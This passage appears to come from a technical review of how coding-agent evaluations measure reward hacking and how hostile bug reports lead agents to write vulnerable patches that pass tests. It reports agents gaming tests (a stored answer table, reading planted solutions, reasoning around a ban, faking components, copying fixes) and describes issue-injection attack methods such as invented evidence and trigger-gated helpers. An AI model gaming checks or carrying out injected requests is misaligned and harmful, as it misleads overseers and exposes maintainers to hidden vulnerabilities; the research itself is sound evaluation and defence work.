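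Developers' figures come from yet other tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a rate of 37.5% for that model on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That test measures whether an agent stays within permitted limits, so an agent could score 0% and still write patch C. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

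### Withheld tests

The 2015 study of overfitting graded repairs on tests that had not guided them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied this design to coding agents with 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the withheld tests combine the same features without adding requirements. The measure is

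Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of withheld tests passed).

If the withheld tests for the report server requested four other names with spaces, patch C would pass all the visible tests and none of the withheld ones, so its Δ would be 1. Patch A's Δ would be 0.

The clearest case of gaming in SpecBench came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the withheld ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. The table was kept partly because the search software around the agent selected versions by their score on the visible tests.

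Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but most of it seems to come from ordinary coding failures. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the withheld ones because its features worked separately but failed in combination. The researchers say the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests in that case, and that deliberate exploits were rare overall. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we'd expect if Δ largely measures skill. Showing agents some tests that combined features cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points. The agents were also writing whole programs from near-empty starting code, so we can't infer much about bug-fix patches from the size of these gaps.

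A gap can also come from a bad withheld test. Dan and colleagues describe a task to list the applications on a Mac, where the instruction led agents to report "Sample.app" but the withheld test required "Sample". No system solved the task. After engineers added the missing rule to the instruction, all five systems they tried solved it. Withheld tests are a good way to show that a patch fails to generalise, but the tester then has to read the patch to find out why.

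### Inspecting the patch and the run record

The run record lists the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and usually some of the model's written reasoning. Testers can use it to detect gaming even when the patch is correct. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task in the automation tool Ansible where the agent found the fixed code and the withheld tests in its container. It ran those tests and then checked that its own files were identical to the developers' versions. In the same run, an automatic filter also flagged access to an environment variable, but a closer reading showed that this access was harmless.

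Language models can do this reading at scale, but they miss some of the gaming. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models the records of passing runs on altered tasks. On short problems, the models caught 86% to 89% of the gaming. On repository tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. The cases they missed included some where the agent gave a plausible justification, like the one about backward compatibility.

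Roth and colleagues avo the need for judgement by logging whether agents open files that give away the answer. They added a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 terminal and coding tasks, and installed software that records any access to those files. The log reliably records this access but misses every other kind of gaming, so the measured rates of gaming are lower bounds.

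Accessing a file is not always misconduct, though. The paper says the README indicates that agents should not explore the folder, but the text it quotes only explains what the files are for. With no other instruction, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the full solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without using the file. That run counts the same in the log as one in which an agent copies the answer without disclosing it.

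Some changes an agent makes appear in neither its patch nor the test results. When Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, a few agents that could not download a software component created a fake one in the container, outside the patch, and their patches passed the tests there. The researchers then retested every patch in a fresh copy of the environment, where these patches failed. Retesting doesn't catch a fake component inside the patch itself, so they also search patches for signs of one.

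### Fixes left in the repository's history

Moving a repository's files back to their state before a fix does not remove the fix from Git, which stores the repository's history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found this leak in the non-Python tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, where agents could use a pull request's number to locate the fix. It compared eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing the later history. No model's score rose, and the largest fall was 8.0 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the same leak in the public SWE-bench Pro containers inflated scores by up to 6.9%.

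Agents can copy fixes from the internet even more often than from the history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding agent. Another model read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 Max working on SWE-bench Pro. It classified 57% of the runs as finding the fix on the web and 9% as taking it from the history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

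The 63% and the 14-point fall are compatible because an agent may look up a fix that it could have written itself. If 63% of the successful runs retrieved the fix, they account for about 55 of the 87 points. The score fell by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 Max could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Even then, the models may not have worked out every solution independently, since they could have memorised public fixes during training.

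An agent that uses an existing fix is not always gaming the tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that learned from a bug report that a feature had once worked, searched the history for the earlier repair and found the answer. A developer would do the same, and the paper faults the benchmark for leaving the answer there. In other tasks, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the issue spells out the fix, so an agent that copies it is using the instructions it was given.

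Leaks do more damage when developers train on the same tasks. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that a model in training jumped 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, because it was searching the repository's history for reference solutions. The remedy is to give the agent a new repository with a single commit and block network access. Blocking only some addresses is less safe. The Center for AI Safety hides the history and blocks a list of GitHub addresses, but warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive.

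### Instructions, test access and permission to stop

Roth and colleagues ran five agents on their planted-folder tasks with increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Agent's model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "Avoid using leaked information" | "Do not open solutions or tests" | "Do not read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
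| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings. The general warning is the realistic one, because a tester who knew about a leak would close it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose, but each task was run only once, so the rise could be chance. In one run under the strictest warning, GLM-5.2 reasoned that a ban on reading the files did not cover running them.

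In ImpossibleBench, prompt wording affected cheating rates much more on short problems than on repository tasks. On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under a prompt to stop and report flawed tests. On repository tasks, the stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored most of the lost performance. This helped most with models that cheat by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but it did not stop agents from writing code that special-cases the test inputs.

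Letting agents stop may be the easiest remedy. The main experiment told agents to stop if the tests were flawed, but the scaffold kept returning failures and prompting another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run and call for a person by submitting a set phrase, the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Cursor found that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when the instructions said to keep working without stopping.

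### One model, three scores

After identifying the gamed runs, a tester must decide how to score them. Suppose an agent tries ten tasks, solves two, fails three and games the tests on five. Its success rate is 20% if gaming counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester discards the gamed runs.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

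| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. The highest figure is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

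Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for estimating how often a user will get legitimate work under those instructions. But it probably underestimates ability, because the experiments with blocked internet access suggest that agents often cheat on tasks they could have solved. To judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, METR used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

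## How is an attack on a patch-writing agent scored?

METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol came from counting the same runs in three ways. Scores for hostile issues vary for a similar reason. Researchers check whether the patch from an attacked run passes the tests and whether it contains the intended vulnerability. They combine these two results into a score in different ways, and sometimes give different scores the same name.

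### Four rates

Suppose a tester gives an agent N hostile issues. Let F be the number of patches that pass the tests, I the number that introduce the intended vulnerability and call it from the repaired code, and S the number that do both. Trad and colleagues use these counts to define a fix rate, an injection rate and an attack success rate (ASR). Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, divide S by F instead of N, which gives the conditional attack rate. The rates are connected by a simple identity:

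S/N = F/N × S/F,

or, in words, ASR = fix rate × conditional attack rate.

| Rate | Formula | Trad and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix rate | F/N | Fix Rate | Pass@1 | Pass@1 |
| Injection rate | I/N | Injection Success Rate | – | ASR |
| Attack success rate | S/N | ASR | ASR | – |
| Conditional attack rate | S/F | – | FCV Rate | Correct-ASR |

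The last column is easy to misread. Chen and colleagues use "ASR" to mean the share of all generated patches that contain the vulnerability, whether or not they pass the tests.

A high injection rate can overstate the danger, because if an attack breaks the repair, the tests will stop the patch. The rate can also overstate the danger if the tester counts vulnerable code that never runs because nothing calls it.

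The conditional attack rate does not reflect how few tasks some agents fix. In the main comparison by Chen and colleagues, the highest conditional rate is 0.91, for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Under attack, that agent fixed only 11% of the tasks, so the attack succeeded on about 10% of all tasks. Claude 4.0 Sonnet in SWE-agent had a slightly lower conditional rate, 0.87, but fixed 45% of the tasks, which gives an ASR of 39%. It would therefore let through roughly four times as many vulnerable patches as the Gemini agent.

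ASR is the best single measure for an attacker who files an issue and hopes for a usable patch. But a low ASR can mean either that the agent resists hostile requests or that it is bad at fixing bugs. If a new model doubles the fix rate and the conditional rate stays the same, the ASR doubles too, even though the agent is no worse at resisting hostile requests.

### GPT-5-Mini on 750 hostile issues

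In the experiment by Trad and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini had a fix rate of 63.5%, an injection rate of 81.7% and an ASR of 52.5%. With 750 issues, these percentages correspond to the following counts.

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the vulnerability | 394 | 219 | 613 |
| Does not contain it | 82 | 55 | 137 |
| Total | 476 | 274 | 750 |

The conditional attack rate is 394/476, or about 83%.

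The fix rate and injection rate alone do not determine the ASR. With a fix rate of 63.5% and an injection rate of 81.7%, the ASR could have been as low as 45.2% if the agent had put the vulnerability mainly into patches that failed, or as high as 63.5% if every passing patch had contained it. If repair and injection were independent, the ASR would be the product of their rates, 0.635 × 0.817 = 51.9%, which is very close to the observed 52.5%. The product is also close to the observed ASR for the other two models, at 54.8% and 54.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.9% and 48.5% for DeepSeek-R.

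GPT-5-Mini's vulnerable patches passed the tests 64% of the time, and its other patches passed 60% of the time. The tests stopped 219 vulnerable patches, but they stopped harmless patches at about the same rate, so maintainers relying on the tests for security could infer almost nothing from a pass about whether a patch was safe. These figures are totals, and on particular tasks the planted code may well have interfered with the repair or helped it.

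### Margins of error

If the 750 results were independent, the usual 95% margin for the ASR would be

1.96 × √(0.525 × 0.475 / 750) ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

They are not independent. Trad and colleagues built the 750 issues from 150 repair tasks, with five types of attack on each. If GPT-5-Mini can't fix a particular Django bug, all five attacks on that bug will probably fail. Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, which for groups of five is

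750 / (1 + 4ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. With ρ = 0 the effective size is 750. With ρ = 0.25 it is 375, and the margin grows to 5.1 points. With ρ = 1, the five attacks add nothing to one, so the effective size is 150 and the margin is 8 points. The true ASR for tasks and attacks of this kind could therefore lie somewhere between 49% and 56% in the best case, or between 45% and 61% in the worst.

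The three models' attack success rates, 48.5% to 54.0%, are too close to rank with much confidence. Because all three models attempted the same issues, a fairer comparison would count the issues on which the attack succeeded against one model but not another.

Some published rates come from far fewer tasks. Peng and colleagues report an ASR of 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands scaffold, on attacks that aim to expose sensitive information. That is 30 of 54 tasks, so the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 68%. The 0.91 from Chen and colleagues is also based on a small sample, about 33 passing patches (11% of 300 tasks), so its interval is roughly 76% to 97%.

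A score of zero needs the same care. On the same 54 tasks, none of Claude Sonnet 4's patches contained the SQL injection weakness that another attack was meant to introduce. Even if the true success rate were as high as 5.4%, 54 independent trials would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% rate at the same standard takes 299 trials without a successful attack. Kaur stresses that the trials have to be roughly independent, so 300 hostile issues built from 60 bugs might not be enough.

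### Deciding that a patch is vulnerable

Tests decide F, but I and S need a separate oracle for vulnerability. The one that takes the least effort is a **pattern match**. The program that Trad and colleagues use searches the patch for an input the attacker is supposed to control, a dangerous operation, and a call that connects them to the repaired code. Because it searches for one particular planted weakness, it seldom gives false positives, but it may miss the weakness when the agent writes it in an unexpected way. A pattern match that reads only added lines would also miss patch B on the report server, where the harm comes from deleting the folder check.

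An **LLM judge** is more flexible. Peng and colleagues give Qwen3-Coder the official definition of the weakness, the patch and up to 50 lines of code before and after each change, and ask for a verdict. A judge like this could recognise the missing check in patch B, but it also makes mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as

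reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true attack success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because it makes different kinds of error on the two systems, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. Their examples are chatbots, but the algebra applies equally to patches.

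False positives matter most when real vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose 2% of an agent's patches are vulnerable, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones. The measured rate will be 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. Peng and colleagues report that 4.3% to 6.0% of mini-SWE-agent's passing patches were vulnerable without any attack, and a modest error rate could account for much of that.

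Judge error is a weaker objection to their largest attack results. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the same scaffold, the judge found exposed information in 2.2% of passing patches from clean runs and 67.6% of those from attacked runs. A judge that wrongly flagged a large share of all patches would have flagged far more of the clean ones. The judge could still err more often on attacked patches, because the attack includes a request for extra logging and the judge could mistake a line that logs an array of star positions for one that logs a password. The judge, Qwen3-Coder, was also one of the four models under attack, so it judged its own patches in those runs. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

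A tester can also require evidence that the vulnerable code is **reachable**. Chen and colleagues run Bandit, a static analyser for Python, and count a patch as vulnerable only if other code calls the vulnerable function. This rules out the most obvious dead code but doesn't prove that the function can be reached, because the calling function may itself be unused, or the call may depend on a condition that is never true.

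The most direct evidence comes from a **harmless trigger**. The tester applies the patch in a container, supplies an input meant to activate the vulnerability, and checks for a harmless side effect. Chen and colleagues checked for a new directory. If the directory appears, the code runs. If it doesn't, the agent may have written the condition differently from what the tester expected, so Chen and colleagues treat the resulting rate as a lower bound.

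The choice between these last two oracles can greatly change the ASR. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent, 80% of passing patches contained a vulnerable function that other code called, but the triggers worked on only 10%. Multiplying by the fix rate of 41% gives an ASR of 33% with one oracle and 4% with the other. For Claude 4.0 Sonnet, the two figures are 37% and 25%. The true ASR presumably lies in between.

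Even a successful trigger does not show that an outsider could supply the input. Trad and colleagues also confirm their labels with a trigger test, but their planted code takes its input from environment variables, which are settings on the machine where the program runs. The test container sets these variables, but someone who can only file issues usually cannot set them on a stranger's server. The 52.5% is therefore the rate at which GPT-5-Mini wrote the dangerous code and connected it to a working repair. The share of patches that the issue's author could exploit without further access may be much lower. Patch B does not require control of the server's settings, since any visitor can request a file outside the folder.

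### Clean runs

A clean run uses the same agent and task with the original issue, and shows how often the agent fixes the bug or writes the vulnerability without an attack.

How much a comparison with clean runs matters depends on the oracle. An agent is very unlikely to write the attacker's chosen function by chance, but it may well introduce an ordinary SQL injection weakness without being attacked. For GPT-5-mini in mini-SWE-agent, Peng and colleagues found this weakness in 1.2% of passing patches under attack and 1.8% in clean runs. They describe a clear increase across all four types of weakness, but these figures and several others for SQL injection show no increase. Without the clean runs, a reader might have taken the 1.2% for a small success by the attacker.

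Kaur makes a related point about comparing safe and unsafe systems. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. If it fails on a new agent, the odds that the agent is safe rise ninefold. If the attack instead works on 85% of safe agents, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A tester can't tell which case applies from an ASR alone.

Clean runs also show whether an attack interferes with the repair, which matters because a sudden drop in the fix rate might alert the maintainers. GPT-5-Mini's fix rate instead rose from 55.3% on the original issues to 63.5% on the hostile ones. Trad and colleagues suggest that the hostile text contained extra implementation guidance. That is plausible, but the rise could also be chance, because the clean figure comes from only 150 tasks and alone has a margin of error of about 8 points. The fix rate rose for all five types of attack,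 but the five comparisons are not independent because they use the same 150 tasks and the same clean result. For the other two models, the fix rate fell by about three points.

### Keeping only the tasks an agent can solve

Peng and colleagues attack only the tasks that the agent has already solved in a clean run. This limits the experiment to cases where the attack has a chance, but it means the ASR is a rate over solved tasks, not all tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands, they sampled 100 tasks and kept the 54 that it solved. The attack succeeded on 30 of those, an ASR of 56%. If a maintainer gave the agent all 100 issues, each with the same attack, they would expect at least 30 vulnerable patches that pass, and probably not many more, because the agent had failed to fix the other 46 bugs. The ASR over all tasks would then be closer to 30% than 56%.

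This selection also makes the attack look more disruptive than it is. A task that an agent solves half the time has a 50% chance of entering the experiment and then a 50% chance of failing on the next run, even without an attack. The fix rate on the 54 tasks was 100% in the clean run by construction, 77.8% under the information-exposure attack, and 90.7% under each of the other three attacks, which never produced the intended weakness. So perhaps nine of the 22 percentage points lost under the information-exposure attack are ordinary variation, but only a second clean run could confirm that.

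Selecting issues by whether an attack has already worked inflates the ASR. Trad and colleagues report an ASR of 85.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 (176 successes), but they tested it only on the 206 issues that had succeeded against all three other models. If Opus had resisted all 544 remaining issues, its ASR on the full set would have been 23%. The full set is also selected to some extent, because each issue had to work on a stand-in agent before it entered the benchmark.

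### Repeated runs and pass@k

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' randomness affects their scores in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise. An apparent three-point drop in ASR from a defence may be noise too.

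More runs per task reduce this noise, but they don't replace more tasks, because a hundred runs on one bug give a precise result only for that bug.

Repeated runs also allow a tester to estimate what happens over several tries. If an agent makes n runs on a task and c of them succeed, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from them is a success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k drawn runs are failures. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks, and pass@1 is simply the average of c/n. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed, or C(c, k) / C(n, k).

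For attacks, c is the number of runs that yield a passing, vulnerable patch. With three such runs out of ten, pass@1 is 30%, pass@3 is 71% and pass^3 is less than 1%. The attacker needs only one success, so pass@3 is the relevant figure for a project that lets someone trigger the agent three times and merges whatever passes. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. For a defender, these labels are reversed when success means a successful attack.

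### The query budget belongs in the result

An attack success rate measured on one try is a different quantity from one measured on the best of many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two chatbot attacks, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The attack with the 89% rate was scored on the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, while the other was scored on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses will include at least one success 98% of the time.

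Converting a single-try ASR into a many-try ASR requires knowing how success varies across tasks. In the earlier example, ten independent tries raise a 10% success rate to 65%, but only if the attack has a 10% chance of working on every task. If it always works on one task in ten and never on the others, the single-try and ten-try ASRs are both 10%.

Rewriting the issue between tries also helps the attacker. When Chen and colleagues removed their ten-round rewriting step for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent, the injection rate fell from 77% to 53% and the conditional attack rate from 80% to 63%. They also compare their attack with one that Peng and colleagues designed for a single query, which had an injection rate of only 1% on the same agent. The difference in query budget makes the comparison uneven, but it can't explain most of the gap. The type of weakness may explain more. Chen and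 colleagues planted code that runs system commands, while Peng and colleagues had most of their success with requests for extra logging.

A budget can also affect a score less visibly. Peng and colleagues report a looser ASR that accepts any of their four types of weakness, and it reaches 62.9% for GPT-5-mini in SWE-agent. The four separate attacks on that agent had ASRs of 50.0%, 27.4%, 3.2% and 0%. The combined figure is consistent with counting a task as a success if any of the four attacks worked on it. If so, the attacker had four tries per task, while the clean rate reported beside it, 3.2%, comes from one patch per task.

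## Can a bug report lead an agent to write a vulnerable patch that passes the tests?

Yes, three research teams have made agents write vulnerable patches that pass the tests for real bugs by changing only the text of the issue. How often this works depends heavily on what the attacker requests. In one of the studies, the same agent wrote the intended vulnerability in 52% of attacked tasks for one type of weakness and in none of the tasks for the other three types.

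Peng and colleagues developed FCV-Attack, Chen and colleagues SWExploit, and Trad and colleagues SWEADV, a collection of hostile issues. The attacks differ most in how much practice the attacker gets.

| | FCV-Attack | SWExploit | SWEADV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice before the attempt that counts | none | up to ten rounds on the target | repeated drafts on a stand-in agent |
| Hostile text | one fixed block per weakness | new text for each bug | new text for each bug and weakness |
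| Tasks | those the agent had already solved | 300 | 150, each with five attacks |
| Oracle for the vulnerability | LLM judge | static analyser, plus a call from other code | pattern match, plus a call from the repaired code |
| Main result | ASR of 15.0% to 56.3% for logging, at most 2.8% for SQL injection | 71% to 91% of passing patches vulnerable | ASR of 48.5% to 54.0% |

### One attempt with a fixed text

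FCV-Attack adds a short block of advice, unrelated to the bug, to the end of a genuine issue. Peng and colleagues wrote one block for each type of weakness and used it unchanged on every task. Each block gives an ordinary reason for the request, such as easier debugging, and examples of the code to write. On the report server, the agent would have to fix the handling of spaces and also record the values that pass through the function, some of which might be private.

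The researchers tried four weaknesses on 12 pairings of model and scaffold. The table shows how the ASR varied across the pairings.

| Weakness | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information in logs | 15.0% | 39.8% | 56.3% |
| Cross-site scripting (a web page runs code that a user typed in) | 0% | 4.4% | 27.4% |
| Code injection (the program runs a user's text as code) | 0% | 1.6% | 13.8% |
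| SQL injection (a user's text changes a database query) | 0% | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that logging attacks succeed because logging looks harmless and agents often add it anyway, while models have learned to avoid running a user's text as code. That is probably part of the explanation, but many of the benchmark's projects also have no suitable place for the other weaknesses. For example, the algebra library sympy doesn't query a database, so a request for a flexible database query makes little sense there. A low rate for SQL injection may therefore be due more to the choice of projects than to the agents' caution.

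A smaller experiment shows that the ASR depends heavily on the particular request. The researchers tried six more weaknesses on mini-SWE-agent with two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. One was the general category of exposing sensitive information, which includes the logging weakness. Its ASR was 1.3% with Qwen3-Coder and 1.0% with Kimi K2, compared with 15.0% and 38.9% for the logging request. Agents are therefore easy to persuade to add logging, but not to expose information in general. The logging figures may be too high, though, because the LLM judge may count some log lines that reveal nothing secret.

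Peng and colleagues also report that the most capable models had the highest average ASR, led by Claude Sonnet 4 at 14.0%, and infer that better instruction-following makes a model easier to attack. The results for individual weaknesses don't support this very well. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the innocent-looking logging request more often than most models did, but it followed the dangerous-looking requests less often. Its average comes almost entirely from logging, where its ASR was above 50% in all three scaffolds. On the other three weaknesses, seven of its nine results were zero and the highest was 2.8%.

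The attack also worked less often on tasks that took the agent more steps. Peng and colleagues suspect that agents take more shortcuts on easy bugs. Whatever the reason, a tester who chooses easy bugs will tend to get a higher conditional attack rate.

### The replayed-run experiment

A hostile issue might work by misleading the agent while it looks for the bug. To test this, Peng and colleagues recorded clean runs until the agent first edited a file. They then added the hostile text to the issue, replayed the recorded steps as if the agent had just taken them, and let the model continue.

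The attack still worked. For logging, Kimi K2's attack success rate was 47.5% with the replay and 54.2% without it, while Qwen3-Coder's rose from 19.0% to 25.0%. These percentages are consistent with samples of about 120 and 84 tasks, so neither change is large enough to mean much. In the main experiment, which used a larger set of tasks, Kimi K2's rate was lower, at 38.9%.

This is decent evidence that the attack doesn't need to disturb the agent's search. The paper goes further and attributes the result to contamination of the model's key-value cache, the internal state that stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. It concludes that watching an agent's actions can't be a sufficient defence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not trace the model's internal representations. A simpler explanation is that the hostile text is still in the issue when the model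 starts to write the patch, so the model can read the request and carry it out. This would also involve the cache, as following any instruction does.

The only full run the paper prints fits the simpler explanation. The bug concerns Django's default permissions for uploaded files, and the hostile text is a request for a web page that displays user data. After the replayed steps, the agent fixes the bug by changing one line. It then writes that the extra request seems unrelated to the issue but it should implement it anyway. After several failed edits, it adds the requested output to a function in the project's test files. Anyone reading the run record would have seen the agent do this, so the example is a poor argument against monitoring. The vulnerable line is also in a file that no deployed website would run.

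Peng and colleagues tried one defence, a sentence in the agent's standing instructions telling it to avoid risky patterns and keep things secure and private. The attack success rate for logging fell from 54.2% to 43.3% for Kimi K2 and from 19.0% to 17.9% for Qwen3-Coder. For code injection, it halved for Kimi K2 but rose from 1.2% to 3.6% for Qwen3-Coder. These effects are weak, but so was the instruction. It covered careful coding in general, but not the possibility that a stranger wrote the issue or how to handle requests unrelated to the bug.

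### Ten rounds against the target

SWExploit writes a new hostile issue for each bug. It has three steps.

1. It chooses a place for the vulnerability. Starting from the error message in the genuine issue, it lists the functions involved, reruns the program to see which of them receive text, and has a language model choose the most suitable one.
2. It invents evidence. A language model writes a false error message, a script that supposedly reproduces the error and a short requirement. Together they suggest that the chosen function depends on a helper function that is missing. The model then blends all this into the genuine report.
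3. It revises the issue for up to ten rounds, using reports on what the target agent wrote.

The helper contains vulnerable code that runs only if the input begins with a particular string. Ordinary tests never use that string, so they can pass without running the vulnerable code. Changing the string had little effect on how often the agent wrote the helper.

Chen and colleagues ran the attack on 12 pairings of model and scaffold, using SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Of the patches that passed the tests, 71% to 91% contained the helper and a call to it. Fix rates usually held up, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent, the rate fell from 26% on the original issues to 16% on the hostile ones.

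The triggers worked less often, on 10% to 73% of passing patches, with a median of 42%. Mismatches between the tester's input and the agent's condition explain some of the difference, but an example in the paper suggests another cause. The task was to correct a hint in a Django error message, and the agent changed Django exactly as it did without an attack. The planted helper appears only in two scripts that the agent wrote to reproduce the bug and check its fix. Those scripts call the helper, so the patch meets the paper's definition of vulnerable. Merging it would put dangerous code in the repository, but Django itself would never run it.

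The paper also removes one part of the attack at a time, using mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Part removed | Patches that pass the tests | Patches with the vulnerability | Passing patches with the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 77% | 80% |
| First | 35% | 1% | 0% |
| Second | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| Third | 40% | 53% | 63% |

The paper's table numbers the parts without naming them. If the numbers follow the order of the steps above, choosing the right place matters most. The attack fails almost completely without that step, even with invented evidence and ten rounds of revision. The first version of the issue, with no revision, still gets the vulnerability into more than half of the patches. A large query budget helps, but a well-designed issue seems to help more. These results come from only one pairing, the one where the triggers worked least often.

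The attack's success also depends on the skill of the model that writes the hostile issue. Against the same agent, 39% of passing patches were vulnerable when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the issues, compared with 94% when Claude 4.0 Sonnet wrote them. The attack success rate can therefore rise when attackers switch to better models, even if the agent under attack hasn't changed.

Chen and colleagues also tested issues tuned to one model on other models. Some worked at least as well on the new model as on the original. These results suggest that an attacker doesn't have to tune an issue on the target model, but the paper gives them as normalised scores, so the absolute rates are unclear.

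### Practice on a stand-in

SWEADV tests this on 150 bugs. For each one, a program finds the function in which the developers' fix changed the most lines. It makes up a helper name that matches the names in the surrounding code, then takes a dangerous operation from a template for one of five weaknesses: running commands, loading untrusted data, path traversal, denial of service and weak hashing. Gemini 2.5 Pro uses these to write an issue that keeps the original bug report and asks for the helper as routine maintenance. If the stand-in agent doesn't write and call the helper, Gemini gets feedback and tries again.

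Trad and colleagues then gave the resulting 750 issues, unchanged, to agents running on three other models, and the average attack success rate was 51.7%. The highest rate for any single weakness and model was 64.0%, for weak hashing on MiniMax-M2.5. Path traversal succeeded less often, at 44.7% on MiniMax-M2.5 and 40.0% on DeepSeek-R. The researchers think a small hashing helper is easy to add without affecting other code, while code that handles files is more likely to interfere with the tests.

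The same issues tended to work on all three models. Of the 750 issues, 206 succeeded against all three, while about 103 would have if the models' results had been independent. Part of this overlap must come from the bugs themselves, because an attack can succeed only if the agent fixes the bug, and some bugs are easy for every model. But we'd also expect overlap if a persuasive issue persuades most models.

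The 51.7% is hard to apply to real projects because every issue had already worked on the stand-in, and the paper doesn't report how many drafts that took. The rate therefore measures how often attacks that worked on the stand-in also work on a new target, and a first draft would presumably succeed less often. The rate is still useful to maintainers, since a real attacker can also test and refine an issue in private before submitting it.

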